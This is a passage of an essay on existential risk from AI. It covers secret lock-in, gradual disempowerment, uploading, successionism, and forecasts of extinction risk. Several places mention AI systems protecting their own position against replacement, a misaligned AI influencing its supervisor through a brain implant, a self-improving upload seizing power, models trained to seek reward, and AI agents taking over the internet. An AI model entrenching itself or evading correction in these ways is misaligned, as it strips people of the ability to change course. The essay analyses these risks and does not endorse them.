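People could live through an existential catastrophe without knowing it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that is secretly permanent, a case she calls "secret lock-in". The evidence people can see gives them good reason to expect their resistance to succeed in their lifetimes, and humanity could spend the rest of its existence hoping for a revolt that can't happen.

Greaves suggests that we could describe this case by separating objective chances from the probabilities that people's evidence supports. The objective chance of a successful revolt could be almost zero even if a reasonable person outside the regime puts it at 50%. Optimism among the survivors of a takeover would therefore be little evidence that they could recover.

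People can also make the opposite mistake and give up on a regime that will fall. Suppose they start out thinking that a dictatorship is equally likely to be unbreakable or to have a 2% chance of falling each year. If it is still in power after 50 years, they should think it 73% likely to be unbreakable, and after 100 years, still only 88%. It takes a long time to tell a permanent regime from a durable one by its survival alone, so evidence about how the regime keeps power would be more useful.

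Gradual disempowerment could be even harder to recognise because it may not involve a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. These would measure how much control people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. On that view, the better test is whether people can still change course, for instance by replacing an AI system that most of them object to.

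Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction between how much influence people have now and how likely they are to regain it if they lose it. A country under military occupation may have almost no influence today but excellent prospects of recovering it. A prosperous society could still make many decisions while steadily losing the ability to reverse them.

### When does a lesser harm become permanent?

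Unemployment, surveillance and dependence on AI are all recoverable while people keep some practical way to undo them.

| Harm | Recoverable while | Lock-in if |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | People can vote, organise and tax the owners of AI | Governments no longer need most people and can ignore them indefinitely |
| Surveillance | Officials can refuse orders, and some courts, journalists or countries remain independent | AI does the watching and enforcing everywhere, and no independent group is left |
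| Dependence on AI | People can replace the systems or change their goals at a price they can bear | Nobody can manage without the systems, and those who control them, or the systems themselves, prevent any change |

About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, and the country recovered. Unemployment caused by AI might last much longer, because there might be no new jobs for people to move into. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how this could leave people unable to afford what they need to survive. Society could in principle still recover if a government could redistribute the wealth that AI produced. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer work.

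The paper supports this with rentier states, but it wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman, like those of Venezuela, live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live comfortably but have little say in how their country is run, which looks more like relative disempowerment. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions established early can survive large revenues that don't come from citizens. However, Norway's government still relies on working taxpayers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

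Surveillance alone has not made governments permanent. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants, but the state still collapsed within months in 1989 and 1990. The employees and informants belonged to the society they watched, and the Soviet Union had stopped supporting the government. A regime with AI informers and AI police would not have to rely on its citizens to watch each other, but it would still have rivals abroad unless it controlled the world.

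Dependence is the hardest to judge because it often makes life better. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* warns that people who leave hiring, lending and other decisions to algorithms will gradually lose the ability to make those judgements themselves. The essay calls this danger existential in a philosophical sense, but accepts that humanity would survive it. The loss is not existential in the sense used here because it is recoverable, since people can relearn a skill as long as they are free to practise it. People also don't need to supervise every decision to stay in control, just as they don't need to understand the electricity grid.

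*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a more personal kind of disempowerment, in which a conversation with a chatbot leaves someone with less control over their own beliefs or choices. That person can stop using the chatbot. The study suggests that the effect could become structural if teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone, even though the teams' work departed from human values. People who stopped using AI would then lose their livelihoods.

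A choice can become practically irreversible because reversing it costs too much, even if nothing forbids it. Suppose a country could stop using AI in its economy at a cost of 1% of its annual output now, but 60% in twenty years. It would still have the legal right to stop after twenty years, but it might be unable to feed its population or defend itself if it did. Its dependence would still not be strictly permanent, since it could train people and build alternatives over several decades. The dependence would become permanent only if something kept preventing that work, such as pressure from rival countries, a government that benefited from the dependence, or AI systems that protected their own position.

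The three harms are therefore more dangerous together than apart. Unemployed people could organise to demand a share of AI's profits, but surveillance can stop them. Citizens could vote to dismantle the surveillance, but they may not find out about it if they depend on the government's own AI for their news. A country could replace that AI, but it may no longer have engineers who know how if it stopped training them when the jobs disappeared.

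## Would it be a catastrophe if humans became machines or were replaced by them?

Some people hope that humans will live inside computers, and a smaller group hopes that AI will replace humanity. Either change might be irreversible and leave no biological humans alive, which sounds like an existential catastrophe. But those who favour these changes think they could be among the best things that ever happened.

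Cybernetic existence is human life carried on partly or wholly in machines. People with implants keep their brains, add devices to them, and remain the same people. Uploading copies or moves a mind from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's workings, and philosophers dispute whether anyone could survive it. Artificial successors are AI systems that take humanity's place without ever having been human. They might inherit human knowledge and values, but they would not be the people they replaced.

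### What counts as humanity

In his 2013 definition of existential risk, Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, because he saw no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species matches what people value. If people evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer have children with humans like us, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they became. Permanently blocking all such change might itself be an existential catastrophe, because it could keep humanity from most of what it could become.

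Greaves sets stricter conditions for successors. She thinks another kind of being could replace *Homo sapiens* without catastrophe, "from the impartial point of view", if it was both intelligent and sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. In a footnote, she adds that non-sentient AI could still be an acceptable successor if it created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

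| Change | Is every human being dead? | Bostrom's definition | Greaves's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets an implant | No | Not a catastrophe in itself | Not a catastrophe in itself |
| Everyone becomes an upload | Only if people do not survive uploading | Intelligent life continues, so it depends on how good its future is | Acceptable if uploads are sentient and live well |
| Artificial successors replace everyone | Yes | Intelligent life continues, so it depends on how good its future is | Acceptable if the successors are sentient and live well, or create others who do |

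The philosopher Émile Torres has pointed out that, under definitions as broad as Bostrom's, humanity would survive even if a superintelligence killed everyone, because the superintelligence would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. Taken literally, this applies even to the machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device. Bostrom could still call that outcome an existential catastrophe, because he says that intelligence may be necessary for a valuable future but is not sufficient. It would then count as a flawed realisation instead of an extinction. The broad definition can also hide a disagreement, since of two people who both want "humanity" to survive, one may want to protect *Homo sapiens* and the other to replace it with something better.

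### Implants

More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals in the auditory nerve, and this has not made them less human. Experimental brain implants let some paralysed people control a computer by trying to move. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, first put its device in a person in January 2024 and had enrolled about twenty people in its trials by early 2026. The device has about a thousand electrodes and records from a small patch of the brain. Implants like this can restore abilities people have lost, but they do not make anyone more intelligent.

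Implants can also do recoverable harm. The American company Second Sight sold artificial retinas to about 350 blind people, then ran short of money and stopped supporting them, leaving users with hardware in their eyes that nobody would repair. An existential catastrophe would take something far worse, such as a single government or AI controlling implants that could change what nearly everyone wanted. Such a regime might be harder to overthrow than one that relied on surveillance, because people would no longer want to.

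### Merging as a defence

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) notes that Musk has said he created Neuralink to help humanity merge with AI. He argues that people exchange information with computers far too slowly by typing and tapping, and that a faster connection could keep them from falling behind AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil imagines a closer union in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he predicts that microscopic robots will connect people's brains to computers during the 2030s. He thinks we would then have no separate rival to fear, because AI would be part of us.

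People who could think faster might be better at checking what AI systems were doing. A mind that began as a human one would also start with human values, so nobody would have to write those values down from scratch, which is what the programmers in Bostrom's smile example fail to do.

A faster connection may not help much, though. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people take in about a billion bits of information a second through their senses but think and act at only about ten, roughly the rate at which a fast typist produces English. If they are right, the brain itself is the bottleneck. The philosopher David Chalmers concludes in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines.

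Competition would push in the same direction, because a person joined to a much faster machine would slow it down. In chess, two amateurs using ordinary computers won a 2005 tournament against teams that included grandmasters, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner.

Merging would also have to happen before AI became dangerous. AI systems improve within months, whereas each new implant needs surgery and years of trials. Connecting a misaligned AI to a brain would not correct the AI's aims, and might only give it a more direct way to influence the person supervising it. Merging therefore looks like a weak defence against a badly programmed superintelligence. It might do more for people who already had safe AI and wanted to keep up with it.

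### Moving a mind into a machine

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described an imaginary operation that moves a person into a computer while they are awake. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull, scans the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the living tissue and the program. Once the patient is satisfied that nothing feels different, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer. The old body dies, and the surgeon connects the patient to a new one. Moravec thought that a person is a pattern that can continue in other materials, and called the rest "mere jelly".

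The operation raises two separate questions: whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Chalmers addresses the first by imagining a slower procedure, in which tiny machines replace neurons one at a time. Each machine responds to its inputs exactly as the neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness would either vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain throughout.

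If consciousness vanished suddenly while a brain's neurons were gradually being replaced with artificial parts, replacing a single neuron, or even a tiny part of one, would take the person from full experience to none. If it faded, someone halfway through might see only in black and white while sincerely describing vivid colours. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would remain, and that it depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. He thinks simulating consciousness is like simulating a computer, which produces a real computer, and unlike simulating a rainstorm, which makes nothing wet.

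His argument assumes perfect replacements, so the procedure can't begin if neurons do something that no computer can reproduce. Philosophers who hold that consciousness is essentially biological can accept the fading case as strange but possible. The patient's testimony could not settle whether the experience had faded, because the new parts would produce the same descriptions of vivid colours either way.

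Chalmers predicts that people would stop doubting once they had friends and relatives who were partly uploaded and behaved normally. He is probably right about what would convince people, but this is worrying, because if he is wrong about consciousness, everyone might upload and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes a technologically brilliant society with nobody there to enjoy it, which he compares to a Disneyland without children.

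### The copying problem

Even a conscious upload might be a different person. Chalmers imagines that a scanner uploads a man called Dave without harming him. BioDave has Dave's body and brain, while DigiDave runs on a computer. BioDave would naturally say that he was Dave and that Dave's house and friends were his. In a second case, the scanner destroys Dave's brain as it works, but the upload is the same. If DigiDave is only a copy when BioDave survives, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could make DigiDave the original.

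A different argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for a hundred months. No single replacement seems enough to kill him, so the wholly artificial Dave at the end should still be Dave. If he can survive the change over a hundred months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours or minutes. It is then hard to explain why replacing everything at once would be fatal.

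These arguments can't both be right. Following Parfit, an optimist can say that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, and that this kind of survival matters more than strict identity. A pessimist can answer that the intermediate stages are essential to survival. Most people would say a ship is the same ship after its owner has replaced its planks over many years, but they might not say so of a replica built from scratch. Chalmers leans towards optimism and is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload. Some philosophers think that replacing a brain slowly raises the same problems as scanning it, and they disagree about whether people would survive both or neither.

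Chalmers also reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and makes an exact duplicate from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

Whether people survive being uploaded matters a great deal to anyone considering it. It matters much less from Greaves's impartial point of view, because a world of happy uploads contains the same experiences either way. If the pessimists are right and everyone chose a destructive upload, every human being would die, but the uploads would remember volunteering and report that the procedure had gone well. People could guard against this without settling the philosophical question, for example by uploading gradually or by keeping a large biological population.

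### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody can yet upload even an insect. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from simulation, which only has to match its outputs. Its example of simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or could report that it had none. Chalmers's argument about consciousness concerns something like emulation, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that imitates a dead relative.

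In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fruit fly controlled by a model of 139,255 neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly can walk and groom itself but cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. In September, Google and its partners published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, the map contains over 166,000 neurons, and enthusiasts soon had it playing video games.

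Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that these flies are not uploads. The model that seemed to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained on one song and made little use of its visual input. The map shows how many connections join each pair of neurons, but not how strong those connections are, how long signals take to cross them, or what electrical properties each neuron has. Programmers have to guess these values or fit them by trial and error.

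A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues report that mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in the first worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated. No one has yet recorded the individual signals of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. More capable AI could speed up the work considerably, since automated tracing of neurons has already driven much of the fall in costs.

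To map a brain in this much detail, researchers have to preserve it after death and usually cut it into very thin slices. The first human uploads made this way would therefore destroy the original brain, and Chalmers is unsure whether anyone would survive that process. The gradual replacement he prefers is still a thought experiment.

### One upload takes over

Uploading could also cause an existential catastrophe even if it worked perfectly. In 2002, Bostrom described a possible takeover by a "transcending upload", assuming that uploading came before human-level AI. An upload would be much easier to improve than a brain, because engineers could run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its design. Once improved enough, it could start improving itself and set off an intelligence explosion. If this happened suddenly, one person could become superintelligent while everyone else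 stayed much as they were.

That person could use the advantage to stop anyone else from uploading. The future might then reflect one selfish individual's preferences, which Bostrom says could be "worse than worthless" in the worst case. He classes this outcome as a "shriek", the same category as a takeover by a badly programmed superintelligence.

An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a year in about nine hours. If it could also copy itself, it could staff a company or an army with workers who shared its memories and, at first, its loyalties. An uploaded dictator could begin with copies of himself, while a dictator who relied on AI would have to keep it obedient. The copies might still come to disagree, since each would have different experiences from the start.

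This could happen without a programmer making a mistake, and even if the upload were neither conscious nor the same person as the original. Human values offer little protection, since history's tyrants had them too. Bostrom's scenario therefore weakens the case for merging as a defence, unless many people gain the same abilities at about the same time.

Giving many people these abilities would reduce the danger of a single ruler but could lead to ruthless competition. In related work, Bostrom imagined uploaded minds handing over their mental functions to specialised modules to become more efficient. If consciousness gave no advantage, competition might gradually eliminate it.

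### The case for succession

In *Mind Children*, Moravec also looked forward to machines that had never been human. He regarded them as humanity's offspring and expected them to outgrow their parents. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. He thinks it is inevitable because no single authority can decide for humanity, researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources over time. Even if all four claims are true, they show only that succession will happen. People could still have reason to delay it, just as most people try to postpone death.

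The entrepreneur Dan Faggella argues on moral grounds that people should consider letting AI replace them if it could carry consciousness further and have experiences far better than any human's. Vox reports that he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. In September 2025 he held a symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

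Few people hold such views, but Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying that those who do "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to digital minds taking over.

Faggella is right that having human chromosomes is a poor test of moral worth, and Bostrom and Greaves would both agree. But we could accept that and still reject his conclusion. The universe has plenty of room, so machines could have wonderful lives without replacing anyone, just as parents don't have to die for their children to flourish.

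It isn't clear that highly intelligent machines would be conscious. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human future is worth 100, a future of conscious successors 150 and a future of unconscious ones 0, and that there is a 60% chance that the successors would be conscious. Replacing humanity now would have an expected value of 90. Waiting to find out, and replacing humanity only if the machines were conscious, would have an expected value of 130. Even if the chance were 90%, waiting would be worth 145 and replacing humanity now 135. So even someone firmly in favor of machines replacing humanity could have good reason to wait, assuming that little would be lost by waiting and that somebody could find out whether the machines were conscious.

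Replacement by machines might be a catastrophe even if the machines were conscious. *Should The Future Be Human?* suggests also looking for separate individuals, and for art, philosophy and curiosity. A machine that cared only about paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make more of them, but it would not necessarily develop any interest in music.

Some people want continuity between humanity and its successors. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that humans need not survive, because AI has learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. That is a very weak form of continuity, since a machine could learn from every book ever written and still have making paperclips as its only goal.

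*Why I am not a successionist* rejects even successors that would be better than people by some objective measure. It favours humanity's actual descendants spreading across the planets, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total value. The best reply to this kind of view, from a comment under *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, is that if we say what makes human life valuable, we have to accept that something else might have more of it. A defender of human descendants could answer that love for particular people doesn't depend on who has more of a valuable quality, because most parents would not exchange their child for a cleverer one. That explains why people may favour their own descendants, but it doesn't give an impartial observer a reason to favour them.

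### Successors as insurance

Being replaced by machines looks more attractive if humanity is about to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose creating humanoid robots if runaway climate change or an incurable virus threatens to kill everyone. Each robot might learn to imitate a particular person by observing them, like the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose owners want it to take the place of their sick daughter.

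These robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would preserve part of humanity's value. They could behave morally, whatever produced that behaviour, and continue to acquire knowledge. They might also restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution until conscious beings existed again. If they succeeded, they would fit Greaves's exception for unfeeling AI that creates others with good lives.

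Someone would have to decide which people to copy and which traits to keep. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voters could agree on this in an emergency, so they suggest that people could vote to let a machine-learning algorithm choose. The algorithm would still need examples of good traits or a score to maximise, and choosing those would bring back most of the original disagreement. It could also optimise a faulty proxy for good traits, and after extinction nobody would be left to correct it.

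Alexandre Erler's reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), questions both the insurance and what it would preserve. Erler suggests that the money might be better spent on preventing extinction. A rogue superintelligence that caused the extinction might want the successors' computers for itself, and if people had a network of robots strong enough to stop it, they could probably have used those robots to save humanity. But he accepts that prevention might fail and that it would therefore be irresponsible to ignore what could come afterwards.

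His main doubt concerns consciousness. He suspects that few of us would want extra years of life if we had to spend them as sleepwalkers, writing books and mastering the piano without being aware of it. For the same reason, a planet of brilliant but unconscious programs seems to him to have little value. He finds the proposal much stronger if the successors are conscious, and stronger still if people could become them. The species would then die out while its members lived on, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction.

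The robots that Lavazza and Vilaça describe would be poor candidates for this. They would learn from what a person says and does, like the model trained on a diary, so they would lack much of what was in the person's mind.

### Going extinct and being extinct

A benign extinction would be good for the people involved, but some would still mourn the end of the species. Torres explains such disagreements by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be terrible if it involved suffering and early deaths, but they disagree about whether the absence of humanity afterwards would also be bad.

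Equivalence views, as Torres calls them, hold that extinction is bad only because of how it happens. Further-loss views hold that the absence of humanity is an additional loss, perhaps because of the happiness, knowledge or art that would never exist. Pro-extinctionist views hold that humanity's absence would be better than its continued existence, for example because human life contains so much suffering. Most pro-extinctionists still oppose killing anyone. Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view.

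The table applies these views to replacement by machines.

| View | Machines kill everyone and live well afterwards | People freely stop having children, and nothing replaces them | People freely stop having children, and conscious machines live well afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, however good the machines' lives are | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Terrible for the victims, but the machines may make up for some of the later loss | Very bad | Depends on whether the machines carry on what would otherwise be lost |
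| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible for the victims, with the state afterwards probably better | An improvement | Depends on whether the machines cause or suffer new harms |

The quality of the successors matters most to people with further-loss views, and many successionists seem to argue from such a view. Someone with an equivalence view would find a massacre just as terrible even if the killers went on to build a splendid civilisation, but would not object if people died out voluntarily, even if nothing came after them.

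Real cases would probably be less clear-cut. Torres notes that knowing the end was near could itself cause despair, since people usually comfort one another with the thought that life will go on. The last generation of humans might feel this despair even if nobody had forced them to stop having children. Kind and capable successors could ease it, perhaps as adult children do for dying parents.

### Consent and the people now alive

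People can choose individually whether to have an implant or become an upload, but replacing humanity would affect everyone, and even a large majority couldn't consent to death on behalf of the rest. A biologist at the Worthy Successor symposium told Vox's reporter that people should let AI control how humans and AI merged, and that only a select group would make it through. The people left out would not have consented to this.

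An individual's choice to become a machine may not be entirely free either. If uploads worked faster and cost less than people, someone who refused to become one might be unable to earn a living, so the pressures behind gradual disempowerment could also push people to upload. People who stayed biological would need land, food and legal protection, and their far more capable neighbours would have to respect their claims to these for as long as humans existed. Without such guarantees, a change that began voluntarily could eliminate the people who refused it.

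The claims of people now alive also count against replacement. They have families, plans and a strong wish not to die, and a successor's happiness would not compensate them for what they lost. But Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that the same claims could be a reason to hurry the transition to posthumanity, because many people would like the chance to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential disaster, because almost everyone now alive would be dead by then. He said this depends on a deep question about value, which he did not try to answer.

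About 60 million people die each year, so delaying uploading or other advanced technology by ten years would lead to about 600 million deaths if the technology would have saved all those people. That is about 7% of the world's population. If we count only people alive today and treat every death as equally bad, then on this rough calculation the delay would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by more than about seven percentage points to be worthwhile. The threshold would be lower if the technology saved only some of those people, or if the pessimists are right that destructive uploading saves nobody.

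## How likely are extinction and lesser catastrophes?

A delay can cut the chance of human extinction by seven percentage points only if that chance is at least 7% to begin with. Published estimates range from well under 1% to more than 90%. Many don't establish whether the chance of extinction alone reaches 7%, because they combine extinction with outcomes in which people permanently lose power but might survive.

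### The survey of AI researchers

The most familiar estimate is a median 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and each participant answered one of three questions about the chance of this outcome.

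| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

On the first wording, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of these answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

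The second question covers only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the first's. Yet its median was twice as high. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the most likely explanation is the wording. Perhaps people find a disaster more probable when they are told how it might happen. Either way, a difference between 5% and 10% in a survey like this means very little.

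None of the three questions separates extinction from disempowerment. A researcher who answered 5% might have meant 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or almost nothing for extinction and nearly 5% for disempowerment. Grace and colleagues also asked participants to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, but this category can also include outcomes other than extinction.

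About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The researchers paid participants, revealed little about the subject in advance and found no sign of a large bias in who replied. Only about 10% of participants had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, and those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates.

The answers are also three years old. Participants expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey described the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon". Kauk still used the 2023 figures a year later.

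### A tournament with separate questions

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers up to 2100, answering separate questions about extinction and lesser catastrophes. Some were experts on AI or other threats. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions.

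The forecasters worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would answer. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction from AI: 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But that group included only five AI experts, and it is unclear whether people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting events.

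The institute defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing more than 10% of humanity to die within five years, and extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, with nuclear weapons for comparison.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
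| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

The last column is rough because it divides one median by another, and the two medians may be different people's answers. A slow extinction would also count in the second column but not the first. Still, both groups seem to have thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The figures do not show whether those survivors would recover, and neither question covers a takeover that kills no one.

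The experts' estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about whether a catastrophe would happen, which the experts thought was 5.6 times as likely. The two groups' estimates imply that, if a catastrophe did happen, the experts' chance of extinction was only 1.4 times as high.

Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. These estimates imply that an AI catastrophe is roughly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to leave almost nobody alive. This fits Carlsmith's distinction between passive harm and harm from a system that works against people. Teams that doubted extinction argued that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in remote places.

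Other forecasts imply that a larger share of catastrophes would end in extinction. Users of the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of an AI failure killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at about 4%, and the chance of extinction from AI at 1.9%, nearly half as high. In an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, the estimate was 5% both for a superintelligence killing a billion people and for extinction, which would imply that every disaster of that size ends in extinction. The definitions differ, but so much variation suggests that people have thought less carefully about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction than about whether AI is dangerous.

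### Forecasts from 2026

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from 19 May to 10 June 2026, again defining a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

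Even the higher figure is slightly below the 12% that experts gave in 2022 without assuming a particular rate of progress, although the two panels are not directly comparable. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives no figure for extinction. If a quarter of such catastrophes ended in extinction, as the 2022 experts' medians imply, the chance of extinction would be 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress.

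The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, even though superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction in 2022. The median member of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

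The revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users gave a mean estimate of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes. AI accounted for about three of the five percentage points.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

People inside AI companies gave some of the highest estimates in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put it above 10%, according to *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry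 to slow down.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano also warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *Forbes Australia*. Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, worries that training teaches models to seek reward instead of helping people.

| Person | Outcome | Time span | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
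| Coxon | Human extinction | Ten years | 10% | None reported |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% | None reported |
| Amodei | A swarm of AI agents takes over the internet | Six months to a year | "Might be able to" | Companies do not spend more time on safeguards |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" | None reported |

Only Coxon and Hubinger predicted extinction. A takeover of the internet could be a global catastrophe, but people might recover, after enormous losses, by disconnecting machines and rebuilding networks. An AI takeover might or might not kill people. Christiano warned in September that most people could die after one. "High risk" is also hard to turn into a number. One person might call a 10% chance high because the outcome is so bad, while another might mean that a takeover is more likely than not.

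The time spans matter as much as the percentages. Spread evenly, Coxon's 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, and the 2022 experts' 3% by 2100 is about 0.04% a year. Coxon's annual figure is therefore more than 25 times as high, though 10% is only about three times 3%.

Insiders like Coxon see systems that outsiders don't. He gave up his job, which is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right. Klainerman reports that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days, and considers predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. Veiga cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous".

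### Why the estimates differ

Forecasters can't estimate the chance of extinction from superintelligence the way insurers estimate the chance of a house fire, from records of millions of houses. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and nobody would be left after a human extinction to study the record. Forecasters therefore have to choose a comparison. Those who compare superintelligence to earlier technologies tend to give a low probability, while those who think of what humans did to other species tend to give a high one.

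People's estimates depend heavily on how they are asked, because there is no record to base them on. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of close to a million. Experts are more used to small probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but in the researcher survey their answers also varied with how the question was asked.

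Estimates also vary because people confuse the outcomes being estimated. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Ord gave a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, with about ten percentage points of that from AI. Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe, not only extinction, and it ran to 2120. Presenting it as an estimate of extinction can make his claim about human deaths look much stronger than he intended.

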